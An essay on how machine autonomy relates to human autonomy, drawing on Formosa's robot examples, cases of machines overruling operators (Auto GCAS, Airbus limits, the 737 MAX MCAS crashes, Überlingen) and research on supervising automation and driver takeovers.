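*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes autonomous people as those who make their own decisions and pursue their own ends. People usually do both together, but Formosa gives an example of someone who pursues her own end while a robot makes some of the decisions. Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself, would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. Her robot makes the tea and brings it to her, deciding on the way how to avoid spilling it or stepping on the cat's tail.

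If the robot makes 500 small decisions for every one of Sally's, her share of the decisions falls sharply, but she loses nothing, because nobody was making those decisions before. If she had to steer the robot by remote control, her share would rise, but she would have to put down the novel. Formosa concludes that more control over the robot would make her less autonomous.

Formosa's other example is Sam, a businessman whose robot picks a shirt and tie and orders a taxi so he can read documents before a meeting. Sam is a harder case because the robot acts on its own initiative. Formosa stipulates that Sam cares less about these choices than about his reading and is thankful for the help. A man who enjoyed choosing his ties might feel the robot had taken something from him. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted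 less automation.

Making people decide more can even be disrespectful. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that institutions may be acting paternalistically when they insist that people make a choice they would rather not make. For example, a pension scheme might make every member pick from forty funds when many would be happy with a sensible default.

The defender can reply that only important decisions count, so autonomy grows with a person's share of those. Formosa partly agrees, since he thinks owners lose autonomy if a robot chooses whom they will date or which school their child will attend, even if they opted in and the robot chooses well. Oshana would probably agree, while Frankfurt and Christman could still count a parent who fully endorses the arrangement as autonomous. The revised premise therefore depends on whether endorsement can make up for lost control. It also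 makes the conclusion much narrower, because Sally's robot could become far more autonomous without taking over any decision that matters to her.

### Taking a decision back

People can delegate a decision and keep the power to take it back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agents, classes an agent as delegated, not autonomous, as long as somebody keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals. By this definition, most "autonomous" cars would be delegated, because the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. If people can take back a decision whenever they like, they don't seem to have lost it.

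The best reply is that people may be free to take a decision back from a machine but unable to do so in practice. A man who has let software do his taxes for twenty years can cancel his subscription, but he may no longer know how to fill in the form. How far skills fade is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from clinicians who use AI. A machine may also act too quickly for anyone to intervene. The owner of a program that trades in milliseconds can switch it off, but only after it has made the trade she would have stopped.

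People also need information and alternatives to remain autonomous. Formosa imagines a robot that decides which phone calls to mention and which meeting invitations to accept. Its owner cannot overrule it for refusing an invitation they never heard about. A tenant can give up her bank's app only if she has another way to pay the rent. Dependence on a machine also gives its maker power over the user, since an update might remove a function the user relies on.

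Even people who have all four may not use their power. *Affording Choice*, a New Rambler Review essay on Sunstein's work, notes that drivers who reject a navigation app's route have to work out another one, and that Sunstein calls this kind of extra work an "effort tax". Drivers who worked out every route themselves would get no benefit from the app. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term "zone of indifference" for the decisions that people accept without scrutiny. Delegating is meant to allow some inattention, so it isn't a problem that a driver rarely overrules the app. It would be worrying if she followed a route she had good reason to doubt.

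This reply shows that revocable delegation can reduce people's autonomy, but not that it must. The loss often depends on circumstances outside the machine. For example, the same banking app leaves its users freer in a town where the bank has kept its branch open.

### Formosa's gains and harms

Formosa accepts that some cases look zero-sum. Corti is an AI system that analyses callers' breathing and speech and alerts emergency call handlers when a caller may be having a heart attack. The handler currently decides what to do. If Corti could send an ambulance without the handler's approval, it would take over that decision. But "human autonomy" here covers two people with different interests. The handler would lose some control at work, while the caller never had that decision and may benefit from a faster ambulance.

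Formosa lists five ways social robots could harm their users' autonomy, but also three ways they could improve it, which counts against the general claim that more machine autonomy means less human autonomy.

| What the robot affects | Possible improvement | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile aims | The robot does a chore, so its owner can pursue something they value more | The robot makes important decisions for its owner |
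| Skills and attitudes needed for autonomy | Encouragement helps the owner trust their own abilities | The owner loses practice at deciding, or at dealing with other people |
| Authenticity of choices | The robot points out a likely bias in the owner's reasoning | The robot exploits the owner's weaknesses to sell things |
| Vulnerability | None listed | The owner comes to depend on a company that wants to make a profit |
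| Respect | None listed | Makers design the robot to manipulate its owner, or to seem to have feelings |

The same robot could do several of these things at once. Sally's robot might bring the tea, cheer her up and report her habits to its manufacturer.

Most of Formosa's examples are imaginary, and he has more evidence for some entries than others. He cites a review of social robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies, but some signs that the robots reduced agitation, anxiety and loneliness. He infers that this would raise people's self-esteem, and so their autonomy. He concludes that the overall effect depends on how people design, regulate and use the robots. His argument is enough to refute the claim that machine autonomy always reduces human autonomy, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

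### One word for two things

Another objection is that the argument uses "autonomy" in two different senses. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, says in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) that autonomy in the ethical sense belongs only to human beings, who can set their own norms and choose their own goals. The group therefore considers the word "somewhat of a misnomer" for machines. If the two kinds of autonomy have only a name in common, more of one need not mean less of the other.

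But human and machine autonomy can still conflict, even though they are autonomy in different senses. For example, either a robot vacuum or its owner can set the time it cleans the bedroom, but not both. The European group also thought the conflict remained despite the ambiguity. It wrote that people must be able to decide which values technology serves, and that this "cannot be left to machines".

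The objection does succeed against the strict zero-sum view. In a zero-sum game, both players compete for the same quantity, so one player's gain equals the other's loss. A robot vacuum's independence and a person's self-government have no common unit, so a large increase in one might reduce the other a lot, a little or not at all.

*The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, goes further and calls the either-or understanding of autonomy "largely useless". It treats autonomy as a feature of the relations between people and machines rather than a property of either. This view fits Sally, who is more autonomous with her robot than without it. The view is less helpful when things go wrong, because someone who says that a machine has taken over her life is complaining about what happened to her, not about the system as a whole.

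### A chauffeur, a locked phone and an unexpected parcel

A woman with a chauffeur chooses the destination, and he makes nearly every decision on the road. It is hard to believe that this makes her less autonomous than a commuter who drives himself, so autonomy does not seem to depend on a person's share of the decisions. A driverless car could serve her in the same way. Her position would be weaker if she had never learned to drive, there were no buses nearby, and the car's maker could refuse to take her to certain places. On an ordinary day she would make the same decisions, but she could not carry them out if the maker refused.

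Now suppose she stays up too late reading the news, so she buys a box with a timer lock and, at nine in the evening, locks her phone in it until seven. When she wants the phone back at eleven, the box stays shut. A timer has much less autonomy than a robot vacuum, yet it completely blocks what she wants at that moment, so conflict does not simply increase with machine autonomy. On Frankfurt's theory, the box may help her act on the desire she wants to act on. If she could open it whenever she liked, it would be useless. This is awkward for Floridi and Cowls, who want all delegation to remain overridable in principle, though perhaps being able to break the box open is enough to meet that condition.

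The case for the box is weaker if her sister rings from a hospital at midnight, which she did not have in mind at nine, or if she has thought calmly about the rule and no longer wants it. An emergency exception would help with the hospital call, and a lock that lasts only one night lets her reconsider the rule the next day. Formosa suggests that a robot might detect when its owner is overcome by emotion and refuse a serious order until they have had time to calm down. Unless the owner agreed to this beforehand, it needs a stronger justification than the box does, because a furious person may still be right.

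Finally, a shop uses her past purchases to predict what she wants, charges her card and sends her a parcel she did not order. Sunstein calls this predictive shopping and reports that most people rejected it in favour of choosing for themselves. She has not delegated the choice, because she never agreed to let the shop decide. If the parcel contains her usual coffee and is easy to return, the harm is small, and she might gladly sign up for the service. Sunstein says that the case for leaving a choice to others depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm a mistake would do, but also that people learn and develop their preferences by choosing. That learning matters more for books than for coffee. If a shop always picked her next novel based on her last ten, she might like every one and still not find out what else she likes.

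The chauffeur makes hundreds of decisions for her and the shop makes only one, but she has more reason to complain about the shop.

### Three kinds of conflict

Counting decisions also misses some losses. The viewer whose video site led her towards bigoted opinions chose every video herself, so on the zero-sum view she lost no autonomy. It is more useful to ask which kind of conflict a person and a machine are in.

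- In a conflict over the decision, the person and the machine would do different things now, and only one can prevail. The woman and her locked box are in this position at eleven o'clock.
- In a conflict over how choices are formed, the person decides, but the machine has shaped the options, beliefs or desires behind the decision. The video site did this to its viewer.
- In a conflict over lasting ability, reliance on the machine weakens the skill or the real opportunity to decide without it. The man with the tax software may have lost the skill, and a tenant whose bank has closed its last branch may have lost the opportunity.

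These conflicts call for different remedies. An override button can settle a conflict over the decision, but it would not help the viewer, who has no wish to press it, or the man with the tax software, who would not know what to do after pressing it. A remedy for one conflict can also cause another. If the software made the man fill in every fifth return by hand, he would keep the skill, but he would probably object to being forced to do it.

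## When a machine may overrule a person: aircraft and cars

A conflict between a person and a machine over a decision is hardest to settle when it lasts only seconds. If a robot vacuum starts on the wrong room, its owner can move it before it does much harm. But a pilot and a flight computer may disagree while the aircraft is diving towards the ground, so engineers have to choose beforehand which of them will have the authority to decide what happens.

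A common argument says that a machine may overrule a person when:

1. the machine is more reliable than the person in that situation
2. there is no time to ask
3. the harm would be grave
4. the person would endorse the intervention.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Tight turns can make a fighter pilot black out, and a disoriented pilot can fly a working aircraft into a hillside. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it began an emergency climb now, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. It takes over only when the path is about to touch the ground. It then rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard and gives control back to the pilot. The pilot can also override the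 system, according to Defence Blog.

The engineers had three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

Acting late also makes the system more reliable. A pilot high above a mountain may have several good reasons for diving towards it, but hardly any of them still apply at the last moment when a climb could save the jet. In terms of Horvitz's rule, the system waits until the pilot almost certainly wants it to act. However, this leaves only a small safety margin if the map is wrong.

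Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The laboratory's page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which is probably an older count. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three single-seat F-22s, so the total would be 16 pilots if both counts are right. According to Popular Science, two of the F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada within about six months of each other.

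In those two cases the pilot was unconscious, so there was no decision for the system to overrule. The system does overrule a disoriented pilot who pushes the stick the wrong way, convinced that the jet is climbing. That pilot would still almost certainly have agreed to the intervention before take-off, and the case meets all four conditions.

### Commands that an airliner refuses

Flight envelope protection blocks some of the pilot's commands instead of taking over. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On Airbus airliners since the A320, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. However hard the pilot moves the stick, the computers normally keep the A320 from banking beyond 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity, or stalling, which is when the wings lose much of their lift.

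Boeing chose softer limits for the 777. The controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it.

A hard limit helps a startled pilot, who can pull the stick right back to avoid a hill without worrying about a stall. A soft limit allows for the rare emergency in which straining the aircraft is better than hitting something. There is no time during an emergency to work out which limit would be better, so each company has chosen one kind for every flight. Pilots know about the limits and train with them, so it is plausible that they endorse them.

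Both designs depend on sensors. If an Airbus's computers detect that their data are unreliable, they drop some of the protections and leave more to the pilot, so they keep full authority only while the first condition seems to hold.

### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and placed them further forward than on older 737s. This tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract it. MCAS monitored readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal tail for up to about ten seconds.

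On 29 October 2018, soon after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, a sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack, and MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software, pushed the nose down. The captain reversed the movement with a switch on his control column. About five seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. He corrected it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The tilt built up until neither pilot could pull out of the dive, and all 189 people on board died.

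The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The Indonesian investigators also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). Two switches between the seats would have cut power to the tail's motor. But the problem was hard to diagnose because the manuals and training left out MCAS, according to the report quoted in The Independent. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic tail movements on older 737s, did not stop MCAS. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, and that crew recovered with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

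Boeing then told airlines about the switches. When a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the pilots used them. With the motor off, they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

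Investigators disagreed about how much the second crew contributed. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's activation as the only probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that they had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the crash, but some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more. The crew did leave the engines near take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn. But they had to work this out within minutes, amid alarms, because the software had given a command it should never have given.

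MCAS failed the first condition because one broken sensor made it less reliable than an ordinary pilot. It also failed the fourth, at least on the Lion Air flight, because the pilots had never heard of it and so couldn't endorse it. Nor did it take account of the captain's twenty corrections. The ideal robot that Milli and colleagues describe learns from a person's orders, so it would have treated those corrections as strong evidence that it had made a mistake.

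Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column.

### Two commands at Überlingen

A machine's advice can also conflict with a person's orders. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives the pilots of two converging aircraft opposite commands, one to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots do the flying.

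On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The table follows the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
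| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people on board die |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS issued its command to climb. According to the cockpit dialogue in a BFU appendix, one of the copilots, with no assigned duty on that flight, pointed out that the command was to climb. Another crew member answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order to descend, which seemed to confirm it. The investigators think the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

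The controller was working alone at two workstations, on two radio frequencies, with a faulty telephone system. He did not know about the TCAS commands. The crew had no clear rule to follow, because the airline's manual ranked air traffic control highest in avoiding collisions, but the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. After the crash, DW reported that European officials thought pilots had to obey TCAS, while Russian officials expected them to consider both instructions before deciding.

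TCAS was more reliable here because it coordinated the two aircraft, while the controller was watching a third aircraft on another screen. The system also works properly only if both crews obey. A pilot who descends when told to climb may hit an aircraft whose pilot has obeyed the matching command to descend. So pilots would have reason to obey TCAS even if controllers were right just as often. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous.

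### Brakes that stay on and warnings that go off

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when it is about to hit something. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) cites several studies in which emergency braking with a collision warning cut the risk of running into the vehicle in front by up to half.

Cox and colleagues also checked the settings of more than 2,000 cars that owners brought to dealerships around Washington, DC. Emergency braking was on in 93% of the cars whose drivers could have left it off. Visual speed warnings were on in 70%, but only 14% of the cars that could also sound a warning had the sound on. In an earlier survey, over 60% of drivers had said they would be open to keeping such a sound on, so surveys like this are a poor guide to what people use.

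Emergency braking rarely activates, and when it does, the driver usually wants to stop too. A speed warning opposes the driver's deliberate choice, perhaps several times in one journey. This helps explain why drivers tolerate emergency braking better, even though it is the stronger intervention.

EU law lets drivers override emergency braking and speed assistance, and many switch speed assistance off. *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports a survey of more than 1,500 drivers that the British consumer organisation Which? published in March 2025. Of those with speed assistance, 46% switched it off at least sometimes, mostly because they felt they did not need it.

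Mistakes give drivers another reason to distrust speed assistance. According to IOTA, Thatcham Research, which tests vehicle safety in Britain, found that even the better-performing systems were wrong in about one event in ten on British roads. The cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 or 100 mph. If speed assistance controls the cruise control, a false limit can make the car brake harshly.

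MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in almost 13,500 survey responses from across Europe. Drivers found lane keeping imprecise and stressful, and about 31% switched it off, compared with 13% for adaptive cruise control, which they trusted more.

The safety benefits of speed assistance are less certain than those of emergency braking. The European Transport Safety Council cites estimates that widespread use could eventually cut road deaths by 20%, even if drivers can override the system, but the benefit will be smaller if many drivers switch it off. Some evidence from companies, whose drivers may have less choice, is encouraging. In *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026) studied 13 commercial fleets and report that those using systems that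 actively limit speed largely found that the systems meaningfully reduced speeding.

### Limiters for repeat offenders

Several American states have passed laws that take away some drivers' power to override their cars. *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026), by Families for Safe Streets, which campaigns for such laws, lists nine jurisdictions that have passed them: the District of Columbia in 2024, Virginia and Washington State in 2025, and Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York in 2026.

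Virginia's Intelligent Speed Assistance programme began on 1 July 2026. Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, a driver whom a court enrols must put a speed limiter on every vehicle they own and may not drive a vehicle without one. Drivers pay for the device unless they cannot afford it. The device keeps an electronic log for the authorities, and tampering with it is a crime. WTKR's *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months* reports early figures of 145 referrals and 90 devices, too few to show any effect on crashes.

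Maryland's speed-limiter law took effect on 1 October 2026, and those in Illinois and Hawaii will follow in January 2028, according to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*. Under New York's law, drivers in New York City caught by speed cameras 16 times within 12 months must have a limiter for at least a year, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"*. Cameras identify cars more easily than they identify drivers, so a limiter may also slow down a careful driver who borrows the car.

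A limiter can be less restrictive for an offender than a suspended licence. Virginia's judges can order a limiter instead of a suspension, so a nurse with several convictions could still drive to work. Families for Safe Streets says that an estimated 75% of people with suspended licences drive anyway. The threat of losing a licence gives drivers a strong reason to agree to a limiter, so their agreement is weak evidence that they approve of it.

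### The driver's own good and everyone else's

Whether the fourth condition matters depends on whom the machine protects. Auto GCAS mainly protects the pilot. Overriding pilots for their own good is paternalistic, so much of the justification depends on their endorsement. A speed limiter also protects pedestrians and other drivers, so a driver's refusal to endorse it does not make it wrong to slow him down when he races through a town.

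If endorsement is unnecessary, something else has to limit the machine's power. In Virginia, the state can require a limiter only after a court finds that the driver committed an offence, and the order eventually ends. The EU's speed assistance applies to people who have done nothing wrong, so letting drivers override it is easier to defend. The first condition also supports this difference. An ordinary driver may well know better than a system that is wrong in one event in ten, but repeat offenders have given courts good reason to doubt their judgement about speed.

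Most overrides protect both the person overruled and other people. Emergency braking protects the people in both cars, and an airliner's limits on what its pilots can do protect the passengers as well as the pilots. The passengers on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed had no say in the design. Their safety could justify overruling the pilots only if the software was reliable.

### The person who is right this time

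Someone can accept all four conditions and still object that a machine's average reliability is no reason to overrule a person who happens to be right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine is right in 99% of situations and a driver in 95%, that there are only two options, and that their mistakes are independent. In 10,000 situations, the driver would be wrong and the machine right 495 times (10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05), and the machine would be wrong and the driver right 95 times (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.95). They would disagree 590 times, and the machine would be wrong in 95 of those cases, or about one in six. A machine that is wrong in 1% of all situations can therefore be wrong in a much larger share of the situations where it overrules someone.

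The objection is stronger when the person knows something the machine does not. A driver who can see that a temporary speed sign belongs to a parallel road might be right 99.9% of the time in such situations. If the machine is still right 99% of the time, the driver will be right in about ten out of eleven disputes. The first condition is therefore right to compare the two in that kind of situation rather than over all the miles they have driven.

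Even with the right comparison, machines will sometimes overrule people who are right, and nobody can identify those people in time. With the first set of numbers, a rule that always let the driver overrule the machine would correct 95 of the machine's mistakes but allow 495 of the driver's. The drivers who were right and those who were wrong might feel equally sure of themselves.

That reply assumes that one side must always win. An override that takes deliberate effort, such as pressing the accelerator harder, can let a driver with a good reason overrule the system while still restraining one who is inattentive. It will also let a driver who is confident but wrong overrule the system, so it suits a system that often makes mistakes better than one that rarely does. It suits TCAS badly because each crew relies on the other to obey.

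Virginia's statute requires that speed limiters not impede safe operation of the vehicle, but it does not mention an emergency override. A driver taking a badly bleeding passenger to hospital may be right to break the speed limit, even if the driver was convicted of reckless driving two months earlier.

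## Supervising a machine that does the work

Most automated machines cannot overrule the people who supervise them. A chemical plant's control system, or a car that steers itself along a motorway, does nearly all the work while a person watches and has the authority to take over at any moment. That authority settles any conflict over the decision in the person's favour in principle, but supervisors may not notice that something is wrong, may no longer know what to do about it, or may have only a second or two to act.

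### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, started with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. These designers rarely manage to automate everything, so the operator has to do the tasks they did not know how to automate and also watch the machine.

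The operator then loses practice. When experienced operators change a plant's output by hand, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, correct too much and overshoot again. An experienced operator who has spent a year only watching the controls may work like a beginner. They will also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

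Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. Even a skilled supervisor needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

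Watching a machine is difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The machine may also compensate for a fault, which keeps the operator from seeing the fault until the machine can no longer correct for it.

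Finally, the supervisor has to judge a machine that was probably installed because it makes better decisions than people do. A person can't check each decision as fast as a computer makes it, so the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If they don't, it is unclear why anyone should trust the human judgement that the computer replaced.

These problems get worse as the machine improves, because a supervisor who rarely has to step in gets little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of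 failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Operators may also dislike supervising. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She described supervision without skill as "very boring but very responsible". Self-determination theory would predict some of this resentment, since these operators had formal control but little chance to feel competent.

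### Better on ordinary days, worse when it fails

Later experiments support much of this argument. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work to do as long as the machine functioned. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient's body. A more automated version should make operations faster and more accurate, but cause more trouble if it makes a mistake.

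Few of the participants in those 18 studies were professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full control-room simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and their performance after a failure did not get measurably worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. It is not surprising that working software helps people deal with a broken valve. The measure of awareness recorded whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. These are good reasons to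 doubt that the experiment refutes the lumberjack effect, but they do not show that the effect occurs in real control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question.

Automation can make a system safer overall even if its supervisors get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches nine in ten, so one goes uncaught every 10,000 miles. If a better car makes a mistake only every 100,000 miles, and its driver is bored and out of practice and catches half of them, one goes uncaught every 200,000 miles. But if the car makes a mistake every 5,000 miles and the driver catches only four in ten, one goes uncaught about every 8,300 miles, which is worse than before. The danger is therefore greatest when a machine is good enough for people to stop paying attention but still makes too many mistakes to be left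 alone.

### The driver as supervisor

Many drivers now have a machine like this. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels according to how much of the driving they do. The table simplifies the 2014 definitions that Wen and colleagues reproduce.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help at most | Drive |
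| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road and do the rest of the driving |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, even if the driver ignores a request | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

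The change from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for the driver, who is then allowed to stop watching the road. The two levels can be hard to tell apart from inside the car, since both cars steer, brake and accelerate. Wen and colleagues warn that drivers may treat a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3. They cite an experiment in which the car successfully reminded people to hold the wheel and look ahead, but some still failed to stop it from hitting an object in its path. A car can track a driver's hands and eyes more easily than it can tell whether the driver is thinking about the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies disagree about how much drivers look away from the road with partial automation.

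### How long it takes to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

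Much of the difference in how quickly drivers took over depended on what they were doing and how the car alerted them. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner after a sound than after a purely visual signal.

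Averages can also make takeovers look safer than they are. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph, and Claims Journal (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. The slowest driver might have responded faster in an emergency. Still, Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals can be much slower than average, and that collisions happen in these unusual cases.

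Giving drivers more warning is an obvious remedy. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the time left over the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time the car allows − time the driver takes

If the car allows eight seconds and the driver takes three, the buffer is five seconds. If the driver takes ten, the buffer is minus two seconds, and the car reaches the hazard before the driver is ready. But if the request comes very early, drivers who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a small positive buffer that adapts to the driver and the situation. The car would have to predict how long each driver will take, which is difficult when the times vary so much.

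A quick takeover may still be unsafe. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged. Many of these drivers were supervising the system, since they had evidently noticed a problem themselves.

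Wang and Zhou looked more closely at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. The danger therefore often peaks after the person has formally taken control. This does not mean that the drivers made things worse, because a gap that is already closing keeps closing until the brakes take effect. In cases where the driver braked, the time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover on average, so a car that stopped helping at the handover would withdraw its help too early.

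### A supervisor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted a collision with 1.2 seconds left, but then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden braking after false alarms. The company had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving.

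The supervisor looked up from her phone about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

Bainbridge's argument suggests that Uber should have expected some of its supervisors to stop paying attention, and should not have made the pedestrian's life depend on their attention. It does not excuse a supervisor for looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

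### Who is responsible while the car drives

The law generally treats the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car as fully its driver, who must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3, some of the responsibility shifts away from the driver. Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away from traffic while the system drives, but they must stay ready to take over when the system signals them to or when the need is obvious. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries use to approve such systems, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after that signal before it begins an emergency stop.

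Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that judged ten seconds adequate and another that judged anything under seven too short for a fully distracted driver. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's participants would still have missed the deadline. The emergency stop is therefore at least as important as the ten seconds, because it gives the car a safe fallback if the driver never responds.

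Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by generally making the person in the driving seat immune, once its rules are in force, from prosecution for how the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is on. The company behind the feature will answer to the regulator. The person loses the immunity if they fail to take over in time after a valid request. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so drivers could not yet rely on it in 2026.

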